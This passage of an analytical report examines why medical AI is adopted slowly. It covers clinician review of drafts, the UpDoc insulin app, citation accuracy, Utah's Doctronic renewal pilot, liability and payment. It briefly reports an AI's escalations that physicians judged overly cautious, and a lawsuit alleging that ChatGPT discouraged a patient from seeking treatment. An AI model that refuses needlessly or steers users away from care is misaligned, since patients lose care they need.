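|---|---|---|
| Writes every reply herself | 300 minutes | None, though she will make some of her own |
| Checks every draft carefully | 200 minutes | 0.5 on average |
| Skims every draft | 50 minutes | 3.3 on average |

A clinician who skims the drafts saves 250 minutes, but checking them carefully reduces the saving to 100. If checking a draft took three minutes, which is quite possible for a patient with a long record, the drafts would save no time.

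A better model doesn't automatically solve this. If a share $e$ of the drafts contain a serious error and the doctor catches a share $c$ of those, the share that reaches patients is

$$e\,(1-c).$$

If 5% of a model's drafts contain an error and the doctor reviewing them catches 90% of those, 0.5% of all drafts reach patients with an error. Suppose a new model cuts the error rate to 1%, but the doctor grows less watchful because she now sees only one bad draft in 100, and she catches only half of them. The share that reaches patients is still 0.5%, so the new model has saved her time without making her patients safer.

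Studies of real message systems suggest that AI drafts don't reliably save clinicians time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes research on about 146,000 conversations, presented in July. Doctors had to do more editing because the AI drafts contained errors and unnecessary details, and this may take longer than writing the reply themselves. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* includes a study in which clinicians spent more time reading and no less time replying.

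*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In real pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they used. The drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies. Measured time savings were inconsistent, yet many clinicians felt less burdened, perhaps because editing is less tiring than writing from scratch even when it takes just as long.

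A hospital can reduce the trade-off by deciding what its doctors should check most carefully. A wrong dose matters more than an awkward sentence, so doctors could check every drug, dose and allergy and skim the rest. This would help more with false statements than with omissions.

### An LLM that can't choose the dose

UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes, depends less on someone catching the model's mistakes. Patients discuss their blood glucose with a conversational agent, but the agent doesn't decide their insulin dose. The FDA (2025) gave the app 510(k) clearance on December 23, with d-Nav, an earlier insulin calculator, as the predicate.

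The process has four steps:

1. A clinician enters a treatment plan for the patient. It sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target, the rule for adjusting the dose, and what to do about particular symptoms.
2. The patient reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and insulin taken, by typing, chat or voice. A linked glucose meter can also send readings directly.
3. Separate software applies the clinician's rule to these data and computes the next dose.
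4. The app gives the patient the new instruction, which may also be to eat something sweet, contact the clinician or seek medical attention.

Suppose the woman with diabetes takes 20 units of insulin a day. Her doctor's rule is to add two units if the average of her last three morning readings is above 130 mg/dL. She reports 140, 150 and 160, which average 150, so her new dose is 22 units. Engineers call this logic deterministic because the same readings will always produce 22 units. Testers can check the rule at its boundaries, such as averages of 129, 130 and 131, and be confident that it handles other averages correctly.

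The app also limits the damage from a bad calculation. By default, one adjustment can change the dose by at most 20%, although the clinician can set a different limit. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells her to seek medical attention, whereas a general-purpose chatbot would have to generate its own response.

The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* says "Not applicable" under clinical studies, and the company's own summary confirms that it performed no clinical testing. The company did test the software and its cybersecurity, and studied whether patients and clinicians could use the app without dangerous mistakes. Skipping a clinical trial is defensible for the dose calculation, because d-Nav already did much the same job. That defense doesn't extend to the voice and chat interfaces, because d-Nav's patients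 typed in their data. The decision summary gives no figure for how often the agent incorrectly records what the patient said.

Some of the strictest requirements apply to later changes, which the FDA approved in advance under a predetermined change control plan. Every change must keep the dosing logic deterministic. If the company adds a new source of data, such as another glucose monitor, the imported values must match manually entered ones with "zero tolerance for deviation", and no unit conversion errors are allowed. These standards are much stricter than anyone could set for free text. But they test whether data are transferred correctly between systems, and a misheard number can pass through every later step unchanged.

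Suppose the woman's true readings are 118, 125 and 115. Their average is about 119, so her dose should stay at 20 units. If the agent mistakes "one fifteen" for "one fifty", the average becomes 131. The software then correctly applies the rule to the wrong number and raises her dose to 22 units. One such mistake probably wouldn't hurt her, but repeated mistakes could give her too much insulin and cause dangerously low blood sugar. Three successive increases of 20% would take her from 20 units to almost 35, unless she reached the doctor's maximum first.

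A missed low reading would be worse. If she says "seventy" and the agent records "one seventy", the app may raise her dose when it should lower it. If she says she feels "a bit off", the agent might record no symptoms, so the lock would not engage. The agent might also tell her a dose other than the 22 units the software computed. The company can guard against these errors by having the app repeat each number back, show it on the screen and display the dose from a fixed template. A linked meter avoids recording errors for glucose but not for symptoms.

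At least these errors are easy to count without a panel of doctors. A tester can play the agent 3,000 recordings of patients reading out their glucose levels and compare each one with the number it stored, such as 115 for "one fifteen."

UpDoc calls its app the first cleared device with a patient-facing LLM, but the decision summary describes only a "Conversation Service" and does not mention a language model. The US health department later said that the FDA had authorised no generative device. The two claims can both be true if the department counts only devices whose medical output comes from a generative model.

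The design suits insulin because doctors already adjust it by written rules. There is no comparably complete set of rules for working out why someone's chest hurts, which is why people want an LLM's help with it. A company could still split part of the problem the same way, with an LLM asking the woman about her pain and filling in the items of the HEART score, and a calculator adding them up. The result would be only as reliable as the score and the answers the LLM recorded.

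### Answers tied to sources

Developers can also give an LLM freedom to write but make it cite its evidence. This is retrieval-augmented generation, the method behind the Belgian hospital's assistant. The software first splits guidelines, studies or patient records into short passages and converts each one into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same with the user's question. It then ranks the passages, often by

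$$\text{similarity} = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert},$$

where $q$ is the list for the question and $d$ the list for a passage. A value near one means that the two are close in meaning. The top few passages go to the model, which links to them in its answer.

This can go wrong even if every link leads to a genuine document. The search may return an old guideline because its wording is closer to the question than the new one's. Or the model may overstate what a source says. Suppose a guideline recommends aspirin for people with a suspected heart attack who aren't allergic to it. If the model writes that anyone with chest pain should take aspirin and links to that guideline, the source is real and relevant, but it doesn't support the claim.

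In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) put 800 medical questions to seven LLMs and compared the statements in the answers with the sources cited for them. Depending on the LLM, between 50% and 90% of the answers were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the answers were not fully supported.

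Newer models have replaced all of these, and a system that searches only a hospital's approved guidelines should do better than one that searches the web. A statement can also be true even if its cited source doesn't support it. But a doctor who sees a citation may reasonably assume that the source supports the claim, and for about three in ten of GPT-4o's statements, it didn't.

If the model has to quote its source word for word, a simple program with fixed rules can confirm that the quotation appears in the document and reject the answer if it doesn't. The doctor then has one sentence to read instead of a 90-page guideline. She still has to judge whether the sentence applies to her patient, and she won't learn about a newer warning that the search failed to find.

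### Utah's staged trial

Utah is testing whether it can reduce human review as evidence builds up. It has let Doctronic, a health technology company, use generative AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. The pilot launched in January 2026 under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. The agreement runs for 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more.

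A patient proves her identity and photographs the label on her medicine. The AI checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national record of what pharmacies have dispensed. She then answers questions about whether the drug is working and about side effects, allergies, recent illness and other medicines. If the case fits the guidelines, the AI renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise, it passes the case to a physician. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew anything outside a list of 192 drugs, which excludes controlled substances.

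| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two differently, with the company checking only 10% of cases. That would be a much weaker test, covering about 100 patients instead of the 1,000 the agreement requires.

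The pilot was still in phase one after seven months. Over the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate. Physicians agreed with 69% of the AI's clinical escalations and found the rest overly cautious.

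The 97% figure is generous because it counts a renewal as sound if either physician accepted it. The reviewers also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem it had never asked about. They worked for Doctronic, although the state has since started an independent review. The American College of Physicians correctly objected that agreement rates alone don't establish that the tool is safe to use independently. Phase one was also small. Even if none of its 250 patients experienced a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1.2%.

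The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) acknowledges some of the gaps in a dispensing record, which leaves out laboratory results, blood pressure and a hospital's decision to stop a drug. The woman with diabetes might ask for more metformin when a recent blood test has shown that her kidneys are failing, but Surescripts would show only that she has been collecting her tablets.

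The officials nonetheless advised against requiring access to patients' full records. They pointed out that doctors covering for colleagues often approve renewals with little review, and that pharmacists in most states can already give emergency refills based on dispensing history. The comparison is fair, because ordinary practice is less careful than critics sometimes assume. About 22% of adults in Utah also have no primary care provider, so the requirement could exclude many of the people the pilot might help most. But the officials accepted that missing information matters most in chronic disease, which is what the pilot treats.

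Their memo also gives some reason to doubt the choice of drugs. Officials describe the list as excluding medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, yet they ask for current laboratory results before the AI renews the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. They also wanted flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, removed from the list. Several clinical experts had vetted the list before launch, so even a narrow scope can need correcting once more people look at it.

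In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling for the pilot's suspension. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) argued that the pilot was already safe because a physician reviewed every renewal. That answers the objection to phase one but not to the later phases, in which a physician would no longer review every renewal.

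About three months after launch, the state had heard of no serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. In its own analyses, Doctronic rated none of the reported disagreements between its AI and physicians above "minor-to-moderate risk". The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefit, because most measurements of benefit come in later phases.

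Phase three would catch individual errors only by luck. If the AI handled 1,000 renewals in a month and five were seriously wrong, physicians reviewing a random 5% would have about a 23% chance of seeing any of the five. Reviewing 10% would raise that to 41%. Over a year, they would probably notice that something was wrong, but most of the affected patients would already have taken the drug. Pharmacists and patients can ask for a physician at any stage, which helps if they have a reason to suspect a problem.

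The FDA has not intervened in Utah so far, and *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reported in July that the agency had signalled no plans to do so. By October, the state had four such pilots, and Intermountain and University of Utah Health had signed on, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

One of the new pilots goes beyond renewals. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nolla Health's AI can write first-time prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review. For now, doctors must review every case (KLIF, *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?*, 2026).

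## How much of the delay comes from liability, money and integration instead?

Liability, money and integration all slow the adoption of medical AI, and the evidence is strongest for money. Insurance claims show that doctors rarely billed for AI tools that the FDA had already allowed onto the market, so proof of accuracy isn't enough to get a tool used. But hospitals quickly bought AI scribes, which bring in no direct revenue, so payment doesn't explain all of the delay. The lack of a correctness guarantee also adds to the financial and liability problems, because a hospital that can't rely on an AI's answers has to pay people to check them and may have to compensate patients when the checks fail.

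### When a doctor follows bad advice

Suppose the woman with chest pain sees a doctor who enters her symptoms into an LLM. It suggests a pulled muscle, the doctor sends her home, and she has a heart attack that night. To win a negligence claim, she would have to show that the doctor owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard of care, and injured her as a result. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* defines that standard as the skill and care a reasonably competent practitioner in the same specialty would provide in similar circumstances.

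The court judges the doctor's decision, so the LLM's mistake doesn't settle the case. Most doctors would order an ECG and a blood test for a 59-year-old with diabetes and chest pain, whatever the LLM suggested. A doctor who skipped them because of the LLM would have a weak defence.

*Augmentation or erosion?* points out that using medical AI is not yet customary and that failing to use it is not yet negligent. Until that changes, a doctor could face a claim for rejecting correct advice as well as for following wrong advice.

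Courts have decided few liability cases involving healthcare AI. *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about injuries from AI or other software, some of them outside medicine. In one, *Sampson v. HeartWise*, a heart-screening program classified a young adult with a family history of congenital heart defects as "normal", and the patient died weeks later. The court let the claim against the physicians go to trial on the argument that they should have questioned the result or reached the right answer themselves.

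To decide whether a doctor was negligent, English courts ask whether a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what the doctor did, and whether that opinion is logical. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that a doctor who follows a tool endorsed by NICE, England's clinical guidance body, would normally be acting reasonably. The paper says doctors would have a duty to follow a tool only if it were more accurate on average, officially approved, endorsed by a body like NICE, and able to give output they can interpret in clinical terms.

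Berz suggests that heat maps could help with interpretation, but courts should remember how misleading they can be.

### How people judge the doctor

Fear of liability may exceed the real risk. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States and Germany to judge an invented malpractice case. A doctor consulted the hospital's usual AI system before choosing a chemotherapy dose for a patient with ovarian cancer, who was later harmed. The researchers randomly varied whether the AI recommended the standard dose and whether the doctor followed its advice.

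Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The table shows their average ratings by the dose the patient received.

| Dose given | Who rated the doctor | AI recommended this dose | AI recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | US adults | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Standard | German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 |
| Standard | German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 |
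| Non-standard | US adults | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| Non-standard | German adults | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| Non-standard | German physicians | 6.07 | 5.31 |

The doctor got a higher rating in every row when the AI agreed, although two of the six differences could easily be due to chance. Among US adults, agreement raised the rating by about 0.4 points whichever dose the doctor gave. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice rules "do not necessarily pose a barrier" to using AI in this kind of medicine.

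This is useful evidence against the idea that the law punishes doctors for following AI advice, but it comes from one scenario. A real jury would hear from lawyers and experts, and might be less sympathetic to a doctor who had consulted a public chatbot instead of the hospital's own system. Worryingly, if agreeing with the AI offers some legal protection, doctors have one more reason to accept its advice without checking it.

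But doctors and hospitals act on the risk they perceive. JD Supra's *Leveraging Risk Management Frameworks* quotes a warning from Mello and Guha's original article that some lawyers' dire advice about liability can make healthcare organisations too reluctant to try new things.

### Suing the developer

The woman could also sue the company that made the LLM, but she would face several obstacles. Courts have hesitated to apply product liability law to software because it isn't a tangible object. In *Sampson*, the court dismissed the negligence claim against a software developer, partly because the developer's licence agreement left the final decision to the physicians.

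Under a doctrine called preemption, US law also blocks some state-court claims over devices the FDA has reviewed. The Supreme Court has applied the doctrine to devices with premarket approval but mostly not to those with 510(k) clearance, so it would protect few AI products.

In most states, someone who claims a product's design was defective must describe a reasonable and safer alternative. An engineer can do this for a car by pointing to a stronger fuel tank. The woman could argue the developer should have used better training data, but she would struggle to prove that better data would have changed the advice about her chest.

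Opacity makes fault harder to trace. Mello and Guha found that a patient has to show how and why software made an error, not just that it made one. If an LLM wrongly suggests a pulled muscle, the cause might be a flaw in the foundation model, the product company's instructions, or an old note about back strain that the hospital's search tool retrieved. Each cause would mean a different defendant. AI can also work well for some groups of patients and badly for others, which makes it hard to prove that a doctor should have known it was unreliable for a particular patient.

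Statistics could partly make up for the missing explanation. Berz notes that a patient could use data showing repeated failures of the same kind to argue that the risk was foreseeable. Missing records could also count against a hospital. In an English case about noise at work, an employer had not taken the noise measurements the law required, so the court viewed the worker's evidence more favourably. A court might treat a hospital that had deleted its AI logs the same way.

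Liability claims over generative AI have begun. In July 2026, Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Winters alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that came before a life-threatening blood clot in his lung (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man*, 2026). ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* reports that the suit relies on product liability law and new California statutes on AI in health, and that the court has combined it with other ChatGPT cases. OpenAI's spokesperson told MDLinx that ChatGPT is not a doctor and should never replace medical care (*Pastor says ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed him*, 2026).

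The *Winters* case could matter a lot for companies that offer chatbots to the public, but it will do less to settle who pays when a chatbot's advice reaches the patient through a doctor. Claims involving doctors may be coming too. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 report that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for England's health service, had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

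Hospitals can settle part of the liability question by contract. Mello and Guha recommend clauses under which the developer pays for errors in the model's output and the hospital pays for poor deployment or misuse. They wrote in 2024 that hospitals were in a strong position to ask for such terms because many developers were competing for their business. But someone still has to work out which kind of error occurred, and the model's opacity makes that difficult too.

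The American Hospital Association (2025) told the FDA that vendors must be responsible for the continuing integrity of their tools, and that hospitals have a harder time finding flaws because many systems are black boxes. Provider groups made a similar demand about generative devices, Vaidya reported in October 2026. Hospitals and provider groups have an obvious interest in having someone else pay, but developers do know more about their models than hospitals do.

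### How a tool gets paid for

FDA clearance lets a company sell its tool, but the company still has to find someone to pay for it. *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets* (Jain, Cheatham and colleagues, 2024) groups the payment options by who pays and what triggers the payment.

| | From the hospital's technology budget | As payment for medical care |
|---|---|---|
| Price depends on use | AI scribe, with a fee per user | AI screening for diabetic eye disease |
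| Price depends on results | Software that improves billing codes | Software that guides care after a hospital stay |

In the United States, a doctor or hospital gets paid by sending the insurer a claim with a code for each service. A few AI services have their own codes, which let providers ask for payment, but the insurer still decides whether to pay and how much. For AI screening for diabetic eye disease, private insurers paid about 2.8 times as much as government programmes.

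Hospitals usually have to pay for a tool without a billing code from their technology budgets. Jain and colleagues put all US spending on health information technology at about $46 billion. That money also has to cover record systems, hardware, security and staff. Hospitals receive no separate payment for using an AI scribe, so they justify the expense by hoping for less burnout, lower staff turnover, better billing or more patients per day.

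A separate payment for each use encourages clinics to screen people who don't need screening, and it adds to insurers' spending whether or not patients get healthier.

### Cleared but seldom billed

AI for medical images is a good test of whether proof of accuracy leads to adoption, because many of these tools had both measured error rates and FDA clearance. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu, Wu, Theodorou and colleagues, 2023) searched a database of 11 billion claims for codes created for medical AI. The FDA had allowed more than 500 AI devices by then, but only two uses, assessing coronary artery disease and diagnosing diabetic eye disease, had passed 10,000 claims. Use was much more likely in richer areas, cities and places with academic medical centres.

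More recent figures show fast growth from a tiny base. *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) searched the claims of about 16 million privately insured US adults for 11 kinds of AI service. Providers billed for 335 uses in 2018 and 6,939 in 2023. Over the six years, about one adult in 1,900 received at least one of these services. One service, which estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan, made up 75% of the total.

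The other ten services combined, including AI screening for diabetic eye disease, were used 3,558 times. Roughly a million of the 16 million adults probably had diabetes. A good trial supported this type of screening, the FDA had authorised it, and it had its own billing code from 2021, yet very few of the people it could help got it through a billed service.

These claims show that accuracy, clearance and a billing code together don't guarantee wide use. But they undercount hospitals' use of imaging AI, because most cleared products have no code. If a hospital pays a yearly licence for a collapsed-lung detector, for example, that use doesn't appear in the data. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed software built into scanners or installed on local systems. More than half of hospitals used AI to help interpret images in 2025.

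### Fitting a tool into a hospital

A hospital adopting AI pays for more than the licence. AAMC's *HHS Health Sector AI RFI* (2026), a letter to the US health department from the association of medical schools and teaching hospitals, lists legal advice, connection to the patient record, testing, staff training, privacy and security, monitoring and updates. Becker's Hospital Review's *AHA urges HHS to align AI rules with existing healthcare regulations* adds cybersecurity insurance and data storage. Neither source gives amounts for these costs.

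Connecting a tool can be hard because health software vendors often store data in separate, proprietary formats. If the woman's blood tests are in one system and her heart tracings in another, an LLM that can read only one of them will give advice based on half her record. The AAMC also warns that buying many narrow tools can leave a hospital with a fragmented system.

Privacy requirements raise the cost further. US law requires hospitals to protect patients' records, and hospitals lose control of data they send to an outside company. Removing names may not be enough, because increasingly capable models can identify patients without them. A hospital can avoid some of these problems by running a model on its own machines, as the Belgian hospital did, but it then needs the staff and hardware.

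Suppose a hospital monitors an LLM by having doctors review 200 of its answers every month, and each review takes ten minutes. That comes to 400 hours a year. If an hour of a doctor's time costs $150, the hospital would spend $60,000 a year checking one tool.

A hospital a tenth the size of another has to review almost as many answers to measure the error rate with the same precision, because precision depends mainly on the number of answers checked. The smaller hospital's review cost per patient is therefore nearly ten times as high. This helps explain why, according to the American Hospital Association, many hospitals without staff for monitoring, including rural ones, have not deployed AI at all. Small practices have a similar problem. *Advocacy Comments on HHS RFI to Increase AI Adoption* (SBA Office of Advocacy, 2026) describes a roundtable where clinicians complained that they could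 not fully recover the cost of AI.

Larger budgets don't remove the obstacles. In the 2024 financial year, only 23% of members of the Association of American Medical Colleges reported fully integrating AI diagnostics, even though teaching hospitals have more specialists and money than most hospitals.

Hospitals spend much of this money because developers can't guarantee a low error rate at every hospital. With such a guarantee, each hospital would need less local testing and fewer reviewers, but connecting record systems would cost the same.

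### Comparisons that could separate the causes

The eye classifier spread slowly even though it had a trial, authorisation and a billing code. Most hospitals had AI scribes by 2025, although scribes had no billing code and mostly no regulatory review. Direct payment is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for fast adoption. One plausible reason for the difference is that a scribe is meant to reduce work for the doctor who uses it, while eye screening gives a primary care clinic an extra job.

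That pair differs in too many ways to isolate the effect of money. A better test would keep the tool the same and change only the payment. Private insurers pay much more for AI eye screening than government programmes do, so researchers could compare clinics that see mostly privately insured patients with similar clinics that don't. The software makes the same errors in both, so a large gap in use would suggest that payment affects adoption.

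The opposite test is to keep payment and integration the same and vary the task. The Belgian hospital's assistant comes close, because the hospital had already paid for it and connected it to the patient record. Clinicians could have asked it for diagnoses at no extra cost, but they mainly used it for information and paperwork. This suggests that money and integration aren't the main reasons doctors use LLMs less for diagnosis. The evidence is limited, though, because the hospital designed the assistant largely for those tasks, and doctors look things up far more often than they face a puzzling diagnosis.

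Researchers could isolate the effect of liability by comparing countries. New Zealand compensates injured patients through a no-fault scheme and bars most malpractice suits. If fear of being sued were the main obstacle, its doctors should use LLMs for diagnosis more than doctors in otherwise similar countries such as Australia. Comparing the United States and Germany is less promising. Juries usually decide such cases in the United States, while judges advised by medical experts decide them in Germany, but Tacconelli and colleagues found that people in both countries judged the doctor in similar ways.

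The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after December 9, 2026, may offer another test. It treats software as a product and, in some cases, lets courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes one too hard to prove. If hospitals in Europe then start buying more diagnostic AI while those elsewhere don't, liability probably contributed to the delay. But developers facing more claims might also raise prices or withdraw products, so the directive could increase or reduce adoption.

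### What doctors say is holding them back

In the American Medical Association's 2026 survey, doctors ranked seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their likelihood of adopting it. Clear liability rules had the best average rank, 3.0, and 31% of doctors ranked them first. Monitoring after launch came second, at 3.4, and more oversight of AI devices by bodies such as the FDA came third, at 3.6.

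This shows that many doctors care about liability, but not that it matters more than money or integration. All seven options were regulatory, so doctors couldn't choose better payment for AI or easier connection to patient records. Only 31% of doctors ranked the most popular option first.

Doctors in the same survey also rated 21 features that might help them adopt AI. A majority rated 19 of them important, including proof of safety and efficacy (88%) and assurances of data privacy (86%). Because nearly every feature was rated important, it is hard to tell from the answers which change would make the most difference.

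Letters from interest groups to the US health department have a different weakness. The department had asked what it could do to speed up adoption, so the groups had good reason to name barriers the government could remove and costs it could cover. Healthcare Innovation's *What Clinical Groups Told HHS They Need to Accelerate AI Adoption* reports that the American Hospital Association called unclear liability a significant barrier.

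A doctor who names liability as a barrier may be worried mainly about errors. She can lose a malpractice case over an LLM's advice only if something goes wrong, so a more reliable model would reduce that worry without any change in the law. A survey in which she can tick only one barrier can't separate the two concerns.

A survey experiment could better show how much each obstacle matters. Researchers could describe an invented diagnostic LLM to several thousand doctors and ask whether they would use it. They would randomly vary its error rate, its price, whether it connects to the patient record, and whether the developer is liable for its mistakes. If halving the error rate raised the share who said yes by 20 percentage points and shifting liability to the developer raised it by five, accuracy would look like the bigger obstacle. Doctors don't always do what they say they would, so a hospital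 would still have to test the result by changing the terms of a real tool.
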